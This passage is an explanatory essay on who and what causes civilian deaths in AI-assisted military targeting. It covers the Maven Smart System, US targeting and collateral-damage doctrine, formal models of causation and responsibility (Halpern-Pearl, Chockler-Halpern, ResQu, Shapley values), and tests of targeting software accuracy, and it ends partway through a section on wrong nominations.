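# Software, rules of engagement and human review as causes of harm in military AI targeting

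## How an AI-assisted strike is decided and where it can go wrong

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, matching a weapon to it and checking afterwards what the attack did. Many armed forces now do part of this with targeting software, which finds, ranks or proposes targets, or helps plan strikes on them, while a person formally approves the attack. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in February 2026, about ten times as many as they could have struck without it.

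When a strike planned this way kills civilians, the obvious places to look for the cause are the software, the rules of engagement and human review. Rules of engagement are orders that set out what forces may attack, when, on whose authority and with how much expected harm to civilians. Human review is the checking that people do before the strike. After an American missile hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab, critics blamed the AI within days, and others soon blamed the analysts.

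A fourth possible cause is the input data, meaning the intelligence records, images and labels that the software and its reviewers work from. Errors in the data tend to be mistaken for failures of the software, the rules or the review. If the file on a clinic describes an ammunition depot, a missile can hit the clinic even when the program works as designed, the rules are strict and the reviewers are careful.

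### One strike, from record to impact

In this hypothetical example, an army has recorded a walled compound at the edge of a town as an ammunition depot. A few houses stand across the road. The example follows the American procedure for attacking such a place because that procedure is public in some detail.

An AI-assisted strike begins with a database entry made years earlier. The US Defense Intelligence Agency keeps its records on foreign military sites in the Modernized Integrated Database, which dates from the 1990s. Congress's auditors, the GAO, concluded in *Defense Intelligence* (2020) that the system could not meet current needs. Defense One (2024) reported that the system's AI-supported replacement would be fully working in 2026, about a year late. At this stage, software mostly stores, searches and copies the records, which analysts enter and update by hand. The rules determine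 which kinds of place are protected, such as schools, hospitals and dams.

A single faulty source can spread into hundreds of records. Kathy Bukolt, the head of the replacement program, described such a case in SIGNAL Media's *DIA Developing Order of Battle Capability for Space*. Analysts found the error once the new system let them see the records side by side. Bukolt could not say how it had got in or how long it had been there.

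An analyst or a program then nominates the compound for attack. Maven can generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). It also runs computer-vision models over satellite and drone images and draws a yellow box around whatever they detect. People are supposed to confirm those labels. The commander's guidance determines which types of target are worth listing.

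Verification has two parts, which the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), calls "vetting" and "validation". In vetting, intelligence agencies help establish whether a site is what its file describes. In validation, a board confirms that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Validation is standard for planned targets, but vetting is optional, and its result does not bind the commander even when the agencies express doubt. Commanders request vetting for targets they consider at high risk of mischaracterisation, because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies.

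Staff are therefore most likely to skip checking whether a target is a depot when nobody doubts that it is. They must also compare targets with the no-strike list of protected places before an attack, but that list is in the same database. If the database records the compound only as a depot, the comparison will find nothing. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* interprets the manual more strictly, as requiring officers to review current intelligence from all sources instead of accepting an inherited label. That interpretation may well be right, but no step in the process stops if a busy staff neglects this duty.

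Then an analyst prepares the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of how many civilians the strike will kill or injure. The fullest public account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015); a classified edition has since replaced it, so details may differ today. The method has five levels. At the first four, the analyst draws a hazard area around the target, sized to the weapon and its fuse, and looks for civilian buildings inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the work stops. If no change of weapon or fuse clears the area, the analyst goes to the fifth level and multiplies:

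casualties = floor area × share of the building affected × people per unit of area × casualty factor

For a guided bomb, a building's casualty factor is 1 if the building reaches into the inner half of the hazard radius and 0.25 if it doesn't. Suppose one of the houses across the road has 3,000 square feet of floor, half of it within range, and the regional table gives four people per 1,000 square feet at night. Six people are then at risk, and the forecast is either 6 or 1.5 casualties, depending on the factor. An automated tool can do the arithmetic, but the population densities are best guesses about how people in a region live, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned commanders never to treat the result as a precise count.

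The civilian casualty estimate also depends on the target being identified correctly. It includes people in the surrounding buildings, but it includes people inside the target only if analysts already know that the site also has a civilian use or that the enemy is holding human shields there. If a clinic is mistaken for a depot, the estimate omits its patients.

A military lawyer advises on the law and the rules of engagement, and a commander approves or refuses the strike. The rules have often included a casualty limit, which is the highest number of expected civilian deaths at which an officer of a given rank may approve a strike. Under the 2015 method, a forecast above the limit normally sent the decision up towards the Secretary of Defense or the President. A training slide in Van Hoofstat (2017), in *Targeting*, lists a headquarters with a casualty estimate of 250 by day and 12 by night,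 followed by the instruction "Night time attack only". If the limit were 30, for example, the local commander could approve the night attack but would normally have to refer a daytime attack with the same bomb to a higher authority.

American forces used numerical casualty limits in Iraq and Syria, and the Pentagon removed them from its doctrine in 2018, as Defense Daily reported. The Pentagon listed the change among the lessons of that campaign. The 2018 targeting manual leaves the decision to the commander's judgement and rules out deciding on casualty numbers alone. This gives commanders more discretion but makes it harder for an outsider to establish afterwards how many deaths a commander was prepared to accept.

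Maven then proposes aircraft or missile units for the attack, compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, and passes on the order. The rules require a fresh positive identification before anyone fires. According to former officials interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), reviewers check the list again 24 to 48 hours before a strike on a fixed site. If something seems odd, they can ask for a computer-vision comparison of older and newer images. But they have to notice it first, and a reviewer who sees only the latest image has little to compare it with.

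After the strike, staff assess the damage. Klare notes that the software can read the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. The assessment relies on the same file as the earlier steps, so a collapsed roof on the supposed depot will look like success until someone reports who was inside.

### Planned targets and targets found on the day

The compound is a planned target, the manual's term for one known far enough in advance to build a folder on it. Other targets turn up during operations, such as a moving rocket launcher or a commander whose phone has just come on. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour with these targets but accept that staff may describe them in less detail before the attack. A single aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may find, identify and strike a target within one sortie, after a much shorter approval.

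An observer on the ground or the aircrew may also replace the full casualty forecast with a "field" estimate, usually made by voice. The 2015 method describes this as a degraded mode that adds risk. It also lets forces attack a protected site without first moving it to a target list if intelligence confirms military use and the need is urgent, or if troops are taking fire from the site.

The kind of target a strike hit is therefore a useful early clue to its cause. Planners have plenty of time to check a planned target, and the typical weakness is old information, since American planners compiled some of these lists over decades. When a target is found on the day, the picture is fresh but nobody has long to look at it, so a wrong label from a detection program is more likely to go unchallenged. Albergotti's sources said that the military uses AI mostly for targets found on the day. That fits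 the history of Project Maven, which began with drone video. It fits less well with the list-building functions that Klare describes, which also work on known sites, so software could still be at fault when a strike hits a fixed, long-known target.

### Four kinds of civilian harm

If the strike on the compound killed people who were not fighters, there are at least four possible explanations.

The target may never have been a depot, because a person or program mistook a bakery's delivery trucks for military ones. This is misidentification, an attack on a person or object wrongly taken for a lawful target. A footnote in the 2015 method attributes most collateral damage incidents to misidentification, citing "operational feedback" but giving no figures. This is thin evidence, though it comes from an institution with some reason to know.

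Alternatively, the target was a depot, the commander approved the strike on a forecast of four deaths across the road, and four people died. This is accepted harm, and nothing malfunctioned. A lower casualty limit might have saved lives, but better image recognition would not have.

In the third case, the forecast for a strike on an ammunition depot underestimated the harm. It predicted four deaths, but thirty people died, because displaced families had moved into the houses or because the ammunition exploded. The US method leaves out several factors that make such underestimates likely: passers-by and passing cars whose presence nobody can predict, weapons that malfunction, and secondary explosions, which are a particular risk at an ammunition depot. The underestimates may also be systematic. Defense Daily quoted the argument that if US estimates are regularly too low, recalibrating the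 process could correct them. That would require comparing forecasts with actual deaths across many strikes.

The last possibility is that the building was a depot until 2019 and then became a clinic, so a record that was once correct is now out of date. Strictly, this is a form of misidentification, and a tally of misidentified targets will usually include it, but it is listed separately here because the remedy is different. Training a better classifier or lowering the casualty limit does little about an old entry, and somebody has to look at the site again. The 2015 method contains a partial safeguard. If the analyst cannot work from imagery less than 90 days old, the commander must be told about the added risk, though the strike can still go ahead. Even recent imagery may not correct the error if the person looking at it already assumes they know what the building is.

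### Where the causes run together

It would be convenient if each kind of harm pointed to one cause, but the causes are partly made of each other.

A program can give every person in a city a score for how likely they are to be a fighter. Israeli intelligence officers described a system of roughly this sort, Lavender, to journalists in 2024. Someone has to choose the confidence threshold, the score above which a person or building becomes a nomination. In an invented example, the program scores 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 are fighters. With the threshold at 0.9, it lists 1,000 people, 50 of them civilians. If someone lowers the threshold to 0.7 without changing the model, it lists 2,500 people, 800 of them civilians. The list then has nearly twice as many fighters and sixteen times as many civilians.

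The extra 750 civilians are in a sense a software error, since a better model would have ranked them lower. But they also result from the threshold, a number in the program that sets a policy on how many wrong names are tolerable for each right one. An engineer may have set it, or a commander who wanted more targets that week. An investigator who examines only the code will find that the system worked as configured, but not who chose the threshold or why.

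The damage tables also depend on a decision about acceptable risk. In the first three levels of the 2015 method, the hazard area ends where an unprotected person standing in the open would have less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. Physics and weapons tests can establish the distance at which the risk falls to 10 percent, but somebody chose 10 percent rather than 2, and a result of "low" from the tool depends on that choice.

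Human review is just as hard to isolate as a cause. A reviewer can approve a bad nomination out of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other available information shows it is wrong. But the reviewer doesn't choose how long each check can take. Commanders set the tempo and the number of reviewers, and software makes the tempo possible. By the White House's count, which Klare cites, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. At that rate, ten reviewers on twelve-hour shifts would have about 21 minutes per target, or about ten if software doubled the nominations and the staff stayed the same. These figures are not estimates of actual review time, because the staffing is hypothetical and reviewers had checked many of the planned targets before the war. A check that looks careless in the record may be mostly a result of the tempo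 and staffing.

All of this concerns causal responsibility, meaning what made the deaths happen and what would have prevented them. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which depends on what people knew, what they could have found out and whether they were free to refuse. A threshold or an old database entry can be a cause of death but cannot be blamed for it, though the people who set the threshold or neglected the entry may be. Legal responsibility depends on the particular rule, and Just Security distinguishes three standards that could apply to a strike based on outdated intelligence. The strike can breach the law of war if planners did not do everything feasible to verify the target. It is a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court only if someone acted with intent and knowledge, which a database error would normally exclude. An American officer who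 negligently failed in a known duty to check can face a court-martial for dereliction even without having meant any harm. Someone can also be negligent without causing a misidentification, as when an analyst skips a required check on a site that really is a depot.

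## Formal models of shared causation

Under the counterfactual test, which lawyers call the "but-for" test, a factor caused a harm if the harm would not have happened had that factor been different and everything else stayed the same. For example, an analyst who skipped a check on a target labelled as a depot did not cause the harm if the target really was a depot, because the check would only have confirmed the label. The test works well when one fault explains a strike but becomes unreliable when there are two or more.

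### Two faults at once

Suppose a database still lists a compound as an ammunition depot, although it became a clinic some years ago. A recent image shows patients queuing at the door, but the reviewer never opens the image, and the strike kills twelve people. Nobody would have nominated the building if the record had been correct, or approved the attack after looking properly at the image. Both faults therefore pass the counterfactual test. That result is correct, but it doesn't show how to divide the harm between them. Correcting the record would have saved all twelve people, and so would opening the image. Adding the deaths attributed to each fault therefore gives twenty-four, twice the number of people killed.

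Now suppose the clinic had two routes onto the target list, and there was no image that would have exposed the mistake. The old record put it there, and a computer-vision program independently mistook delivery trucks in the yard for military ones. Either nomination was enough, so neither fault passes the test, because correcting only one would not have prevented the strike. Separate inquiries into the software and the database could each truthfully report that the strike would have happened without the fault it examined, and by that test the deaths would have no cause.

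### Actual causation

An influential repair comes from the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations* (2005). Their subject is "actual causation", meaning what caused one particular event, as opposed to general tendencies such as smoking causing cancer. They describe the event with variables, for example whether the record was wrong, and with equations that fix how each variable depends on the others. If both faults are necessary, the equation for the clinic is

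strike = wrong record AND skipped image check

and if either is enough, it is

strike = wrong record OR wrong label from the program

The equations represent causation in only one direction. In the first equation, correcting the record cancels the strike, but not vice versa.

A factor is an actual cause of the harm if it meets three conditions. First, the factor and the harm must both have occurred. Second, the harm must depend on the factor under some contingency, which means that investigators may change other facts of the case before they apply the counterfactual test, as long as they don't change the process that actually produced the harm. Third, the cause must contain nothing superfluous. If an arsonist drops a match and sneezes, dropping the match is a cause of the fire, but dropping the match and sneezing is not.

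For the clinic with two routes onto the list, the permitted contingency is that the program labelled the trucks correctly. In that contingency, the strike depends on the record, so the wrong record is a cause. The program's wrong label is also a cause, because the strike depends on the label if the record is instead assumed to be correct.

The rule about leaving the actual process alone matters when one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without her throw, so her throw is not a cause under the plain counterfactual test. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition it is a cause, because whether the bottle breaks depends on her throw if Billy doesn't throw. Billy's throw is not a cause, because his rock never hit the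 bottle, and when the model holds that fact fixed, his throw makes no difference. Similarly, if a drone destroys a house minutes before an aircraft arrives to strike the same wrong coordinates, the drone strike is a cause of the destruction even though the aircraft would have destroyed the house anyway.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, tightened the definition so that investigators may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. For the clinic with two routes, this means that the record and the program are the cause together, and each fault is only part of it. Where both faults are necessary, each remains a full cause. *What caused what?* (2017), a rival account, gives the opposite answers. When both faults are necessary, the pair is the cause, and when either would be enough, one of them is the cause but it is indeterminate which.

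Halpern admits that he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one. This may not matter much for a strike investigation, because all of these definitions depend on the same information: what happened in what order, and what would have happened under each combination of repairs. They differ over which factors count as causes. An investigator who publishes this information has given readers nearly everything the definitions could add.

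Thresholds also affect what counts as a cause. Halpern imagines two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river and kill the fish. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If it takes 80, only the bigger polluter is a cause under the revised definition, because the other company's waste made no difference. If it takes 50, neither company is a cause alone, but the two together are. The score threshold in a targeting program can work the same way. Suppose one false report adds 100 points to a civilian's score and another adds 60. The 60-point report is a cause of the nomination if the threshold is 120, but not if it is 80. A policy decision about the threshold can therefore determine whether a data error is a cause of death, even when the data stay the same.

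The choice of variables matters even more, because in Halpern and Pearl's framework nothing that the model leaves in the background can be a cause. Oxygen, for example, cannot be a cause in a model of a forest fire that takes it for granted. That is sensible in a forest but might not be on Mount Everest, where oxygen is scarce. Similarly, an inquiry that models the database, the software and the reviewer but takes the casualty limit for granted cannot find that the limit caused anything. Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence on the model as a strength, since it shifts the argument to which model describes the world better. That is reasonable, but it means that whoever writes an inquiry's terms of reference partly determines which causes it can find.

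Ideas of what is normal may have the same effect. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement of the definition that takes account of normality, because people's sense of what is typical affects what they call a cause. A skipped check attracts attention because it departs from routine. When a strike kills the forecast number of bystanders under a standing limit, that is routine, so the accepted harm can seem to have no cause except the war.

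### Degree of responsibility

In all these definitions a factor either is a cause or isn't. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), add a measure of how much each cause mattered:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make the factor decisive. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every supporter's vote is decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides first, so k is 5 and the degree is 1/6. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

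Suppose three reviewers all approve a wrong nomination. If one objection would have stopped the strike, each reviewer's degree of responsibility is 1. If two objections were needed, a reviewer's approval would become decisive only after one colleague objected, so each degree is 1/2. If all three were needed, each degree is 1/3. The three reviewers' degrees add up to 3, 1.5 and 1 in these cases, so they are not shares of the harm.

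The formula considers only the shortest route to prevention, which can hide real differences. If a commander will cancel a strike only if the military lawyer and at least one of two analysts object, and all three stay silent, each has a degree of 1/2, even though the lawyer's objection was essential and only one analyst's was needed. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes this criticism with a three-player example of the same form. The alternative it favours builds on the Shapley value, an averaging method explained below, which would give the lawyer 2/3 and each analyst 1/6.

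Chockler and Halpern also propose using the degree to measure fault tolerance, which may be more useful to an army. Suppose all three reviewers object to a wrong nomination when one objection was enough. Each then has a degree of 1/3 for stopping the strike, and the strike would still have been stopped if two of them had missed the error. If only one reviewer objected, that reviewer's degree is 1, and one more lapse would have led to an attack on the clinic. An army could calculate these degrees from the errors it catches, without waiting for a wrongful strike.

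Chockler and Halpern distinguish degree of responsibility from degree of blame, which depends on what a person believed, or should have believed, before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. That marksman's degree of responsibility for the death is 1 and the others' is 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. A reviewer who approves nominations from a list with a known error rate is in a similar position, since the blame for each approval doesn't depend on whether that nomination later proves to be wrong.

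### The ResQu model

Chockler and Halpern's measure looks back at a single event whose facts are known. Designers and commanders may want to know something else, which is how far people determine what a system does across many decisions. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a measure of this based on information theory:

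human responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is what the combined system does, such as attack or hold fire, and Y is what the automation contributes. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy and a certain outcome has none. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once Y is known. The ratio H(Z | Y)/H(Z) is 0 if the automation's contribution fully determines the outcome and 1 if it gives no information about it.

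Their main example is a weapon that detects objects and sorts them into targets and "noise", meaning things that resemble targets but nobody should attack. The operator sees the classification, has some separate information about the object and makes the final decision. The machine and the operator each have a "sensitivity", which is how far apart targets and noise appear to them, in standard deviations. In the numerical version, one object in five is a target, and sensitivities range from 0.6 (poor) to 3 (good).

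When the machine was more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's responsibility fell below 20 percent, even though the operator could always overrule the machine. When it was more than three times as sensitive, the operator's responsibility was close to zero. With equal sensitivities, it was 40 to 60 percent if both were good at the task and 60 to 80 percent if both were bad, because an operator has little reason to defer to a bad machine. Douer and Meyer conclude that human responsibility is often low even when people have major functions, so a policy of keeping a human in the loop can mislead. Responsibility in their model was also the same whether the operator had to approve each attack or could only stop it, although that result ignores time pressure.

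The operator's influence rose when the operator and the designers weighed mistakes differently. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's responsibility rose from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent when their thresholds for calling something a target differed by more than a factor of ten. On this model, the rules of engagement affect how much human review matters, because an officer with strict orders to avoid civilian deaths will have more influence over a permissive machine than an officer who shares its tolerance for error.

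These figures describe an ideal operator who is perfectly rational and knows exactly how reliable the machine is. Douer and Meyer later compared real people with this ideal in laboratory experiments. The model also assumes that the operator's information is independent of the machine's, which is doubtful in targeting because reviewers and software often work from the same database. A reviewer who has nothing to add to the machine's information has little reason to depart from its advice, so in that respect the published figures may be too high. The score is an average over many decisions, so it cannot show whether the reviewer caused a particular strike.

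The score measures influence, which is different from quality. In an invented test, a program recommends "attack" and "hold" equally often, and a reviewer reverses 10 percent of each at random. The outcome still has 1 bit of entropy. For someone who knows the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.47 bits

so the reviewer has 47 percent of the responsibility. If the program was right 90 percent of the time, this reviewer has cut the accuracy to 82 percent. Another reviewer might reverse only the program's errors. If those errors were split evenly between the two recommendations, that reviewer would raise the accuracy to 100 percent and get exactly the same score. A reviewer who studied every case and rightly agreed each time would score zero, and so would one who approved everything unread. A high score is therefore no evidence that review protects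 anyone, and a low one is no proof of negligence.

### Dividing the harm of a campaign

Most formal work that divides harm into shares adding up to the total uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. The method changes the factors one at a time, measures how much each change affects the harm, repeats this for every possible order and averages the results for each factor.

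In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) divide responsibility for a crash between two self-driving cars that meet at a snowy junction and don't brake. If they had braked, the first car would have failed to stop 20 percent of the time and the second 60 percent. The chance of a crash would then have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, the lowest possible. The first car's failure to brake raises the chance of a crash by 0.48 if the second car brakes and by 0.80 if it doesn't, so its share of responsibility is the average, 0.64. The same calculation gives the second car a share of 0.24. The two shares add up to 0.88, the avoidable part of the risk.

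The car with the better brakes is assigned the larger share in causing the crash because it could have done more to prevent it. By the same logic, a skilled reviewer with plenty of time who lets an error through has a larger share in causing the harm than a rushed one who would probably have missed the error.

The following bombing campaign is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. Software nominates 1,000 people, of whom 900 are fighters and 100 are civilians it has mistaken for fighters. Reviewers catch none of the errors, and the army attacks everyone on the list. Under the rules in force, each strike kills five bystanders on average. A strike on a fighter therefore kills five civilians and a strike on a wrongly targeted person kills six:

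100 × 6 + 900 × 5 = 5,100 civilian deaths

Three reforms are possible. Better software would nominate the same 900 fighters but only 20 civilians. Better review would catch 80 percent of the wrong nominations. Stricter rules would leave the list unchanged but limit bystander deaths to an average of 0.5 per strike, through smaller weapons or strikes at a different time of day.

| Reforms in place | Civilians wrongly targeted | All civilian deaths | Lives saved |
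|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5,100 | 0 |
| Software | 20 | 4,620 | 480 |
| Review | 20 | 4,620 | 480 |
| Rules | 100 | 600 | 4,500 |
| Software and review | 4 | 4,524 | 576 |
| Software and rules | 20 | 480 | 4,620 |
| Review and rules | 20 | 480 | 4,620 |
| All three | 4 | 456 | 4,644 |

The lives saved by each reform on its own add up to 5,460, more than the 4,644 saved by all three together and more than the 5,100 people who died. The reforms' effects overlap because reviewers cannot catch an error that the software no longer makes, and because cancelling a wrong strike also spares bystanders whom stricter rules would have protected.

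Shapley averaging removes the overlap by averaging each reform's effect over the six orders in which the reforms could be introduced. Better software saves 480 lives in each of the two orders where it comes first, 96 when it follows only review, 120 when it follows only the rules, and 24 in each of the two orders where it comes last. The average is 204. Review is also credited with 204, and the rules with 4,236, or 91 percent of the total.

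The rules' large share depends on which deaths the example counts. If it counts only people the army wrongly targeted, the baseline is 100 deaths, the software and the review each get a share of 48, and the rules get nothing. Someone could therefore cite this campaign accurately to blame either the AI or the rules, depending on which column of the table they used.

The result also depends on which reforms are compared. The stricter rules cut bystander deaths by nine-tenths, a drastic change. Reducing bystander deaths from 5 to 4.52 per strike, just under a tenth, would save 480 lives, as many as removing four-fifths of the software's errors. The mathematics does not determine which alternative is the fair one. A reasonable choice might be what the same army did in an earlier campaign, or what it could have done without losing the military benefit, though this example leaves out military benefit.

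*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives the strongest argument for using the Shapley value to divide a group's blame. The Shapley value is the only method that meets the paper's three requirements: members' shares add up to the group's total blame, shares don't depend on members' names, and anyone whose contribution to every possible subgroup increases gets at least as large a share as before. It also avoids a weakness of the counterfactual test when many people act together. In the paper's example, a hundred fishermen empty a lake that could have survived overfishing by nine of them. One person's restraint would have changed nothing, but the group could have saved the fish, and the Shapley value divides the group's blame among them.

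Even a unique method can produce numbers that don't mean very much. According to the survey *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), the values of such a measure may be meaningful only for ranking events by their causal relevance. That seems right for the campaign, where it is safer to conclude that the rules mattered most than to rely on the figure of 91 percent.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that Shapley methods tend to put too much blame on whoever contributes most to a task. They call an error by the joint system avoidable if people working alone would not have made it. This comparison is useful for AI targeting. However, if people would have made the same error and no warning was given, the paper still assigns responsibility to the AI and to the designer of its warning mechanism, even though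 a warning would have changed nothing. This may be a good standard for building machines, but it does not identify what caused the harm.

### The effect of scale

The table treats the number of nominations as a background condition, so under Halpern and Pearl's account that number can never be a cause. If the army doubled the list to 1,800 fighters and 200 civilians, civilian deaths would double to 10,200. The software would still be wrong one time in ten, the reviewers would perform no worse and each strike would still kill five bystanders, so an audit of each part would find no new fault.

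This matters because speed is one of the main reasons for buying such software. If the software in the invented campaign raised the number of strikes tenfold, as CSIS estimated for Maven, an army without it would have killed about 510 civilians, simply because it made a tenth of the strikes and not because of any difference in accuracy.

The software made a longer list possible, and commanders decided to attack everyone on it. Both factors were again necessary, so the extra deaths can't be attributed to the software alone. The comparison also holds only if the army would have done less without the software. If it would have shelled whole districts instead, the software might have saved lives. What the army would otherwise have done is probably the hardest counterfactual to establish for a real campaign, and it can matter more than the error rate.

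### Whether the parts have separate shares

Many people who study accidents doubt that harm caused by an interacting system can be divided into separate shares. Friedenberg and Halpern cite an early version of this doubt from Cooper, who in 1968 compared collective responsibility to a good stew. The flavour comes from the combination of ingredients, so no ingredient supplies a fixed amount of it. If harm works like that, there is no reason to expect individual shares to add up to the whole.

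The engineering version comes from Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, who argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that accident models should go beyond assigning blame and cover all the factors involved, including social and organisational ones. Psych Safety, in a summary of that work under the same title, adds that investigators choose where to stop tracing events back, and usually choose a convenient point. According to slides from the same school of thought, hosted by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, operators are almost always in the chain of events, so an investigator can always pick something they did as the root cause.

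The trade magazine Control quoted Leveson as saying that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed", because the problem is in the design and in how the components interact. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) also argues that standard tools such as fault trees rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete.

The clinic case fits this description quite well. Every part could have met its specification. The database stored what analysts had entered, the program ranked those entries, and a reviewer might have compared the nomination with the same file.

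*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person often takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technology from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off backup pumps because they believed there was too much water in the system, and newspapers blamed the accident on human error. But a relief valve had jammed open, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a critical tank, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks with a troublesome pipe.

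Natali Gbele makes a related argument about AI targeting in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026). An internal American report had attributed the Minab strike to human error rather than the technology. Gbele responds that the person making the final decision relies on a chain of collection, analysis and classification that software may already have shaped, so separating human error from the AI system may overlook part of the cause. Gbele writes that the software could have carried the false label forward, but accepts that people also make such mistakes without software. The software's role is therefore a possibility that only evidence about the strike can confirm or rule out.

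These are good reasons to distrust a precise percentage, but they are much weaker objections to comparing interventions. A comparison requires an estimate of how the outcome changes when one factor changes, and this can be made without assigning shares. *The Reasons for Accidents*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article about Leveson's work, gives an example. In one seven-year period of the late nineteenth century, about 16,000 railway workers died while coupling trains, and managers attributed the deaths to worker error. The fatality rate dropped after the government outlawed coupling by hand. The workers may well have made mistakes, but changing the task still prevented deaths, and people could see this without dividing responsibility between worker and machine.

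The same analysis applies to Three Mile Island. Elish accepts that the operators' actions led to the accident and made it worse. The accident would probably have stayed minor if they had left the pumps running, and they would probably have done so if the control room had shown the water level. Early newspaper coverage concentrated on what better operators would have done and paid little attention to the difference a better control room would have made.

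Interaction does change how to make the comparison, because the counterfactual test holds everything else fixed, while organisations react to changes. An army with more accurate software may trust it with a longer list of targets, and its reviewers may look less closely. In the invented campaign, better software saves 480 lives if the army attacks the same 900 fighters. If commanders respond by doubling the list, deaths rise from 5,100 to 9,240. Both results are correct, but the first isolates the effect of accuracy and the second includes the commanders' response to it. Comparing real campaigns before and after a change includes such reactions, along with anything else that changed at the time, while replaying a single strike with one part altered leaves them out.

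## Controlled tests of targeting software and of the people who review it

A controlled test changes one part of a system, keeps the rest fixed and measures the difference. Nobody can rerun a real strike this way, but researchers can give a recognition program new images or give a volunteer deliberately wrong advice. Such tests can show how often software of this kind makes mistakes, how often people catch them, and what makes people catch more or fewer, though they can't establish what caused a particular death.

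### Maven's accuracy

The most widely quoted figures on Maven are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

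Livingstone doesn't specify what the objects were, or whether an error meant missing a tank, drawing a box around a rock or mistaking one kind of truck for another. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) gives another account of the lowest figure, linking it to desert terrain such as western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. The two accounts may describe the same test or different ones.

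A 2024 average is also weak evidence about the models of 2026, because this software changes so fast. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Project Maven, said that the models did badly in Ukraine in early 2022 because nobody had adapted them to snow or tanks. American staff gathered more satellite images, pressed technology companies to retrain the models overnight, and then began finding Russian vehicles. Retraining has probably improved the models since 2024 on familiar ground, but a new landscape could still bring the rate down.

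Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a 2021 Air Force test in which an experimental program did badly on unfamiliar images. The program had been trained to recognise a single surface-to-surface missile seen at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it images of several missiles, taken by another sensor from almost directly above. It was right about 25 percent of the time, but its confidence scores averaged around 90 percent. Major General Daniel Simpson, who reported the result, blamed the training data. For a reviewer, the false confidence may be worse than the low accuracy, because the scores don't show which answers need a second look.

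Despite the 60 and 84 percent results, people do not always outperform the software. Manson reported that in Afghanistan it began to pick out people whom human screeners had missed in the same video. But finding an object is only the first part of identifying a lawful target. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and took off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm. If Barakat's account is right, the attack was a misidentification, even though an accuracy test on objects would count Maven's detection of the vehicle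 as a success.

### From accuracy to wrong nominations

Suppose a program really does get 60 percent right. It is tempting to conclude that 40 percent of its nominations are wrong, but the share of wrong nominations depends on three other numbers:

wrong share = (1 − p) × f / [p × h + (1 − p) × f]

Here p is the proportion of vehicles in view that are military, h is the proportion of military vehicles that the program flags, and f is the proportion of civilian vehicles that it flags by mistake. A single accuracy figure is not enough to work out any of the three.

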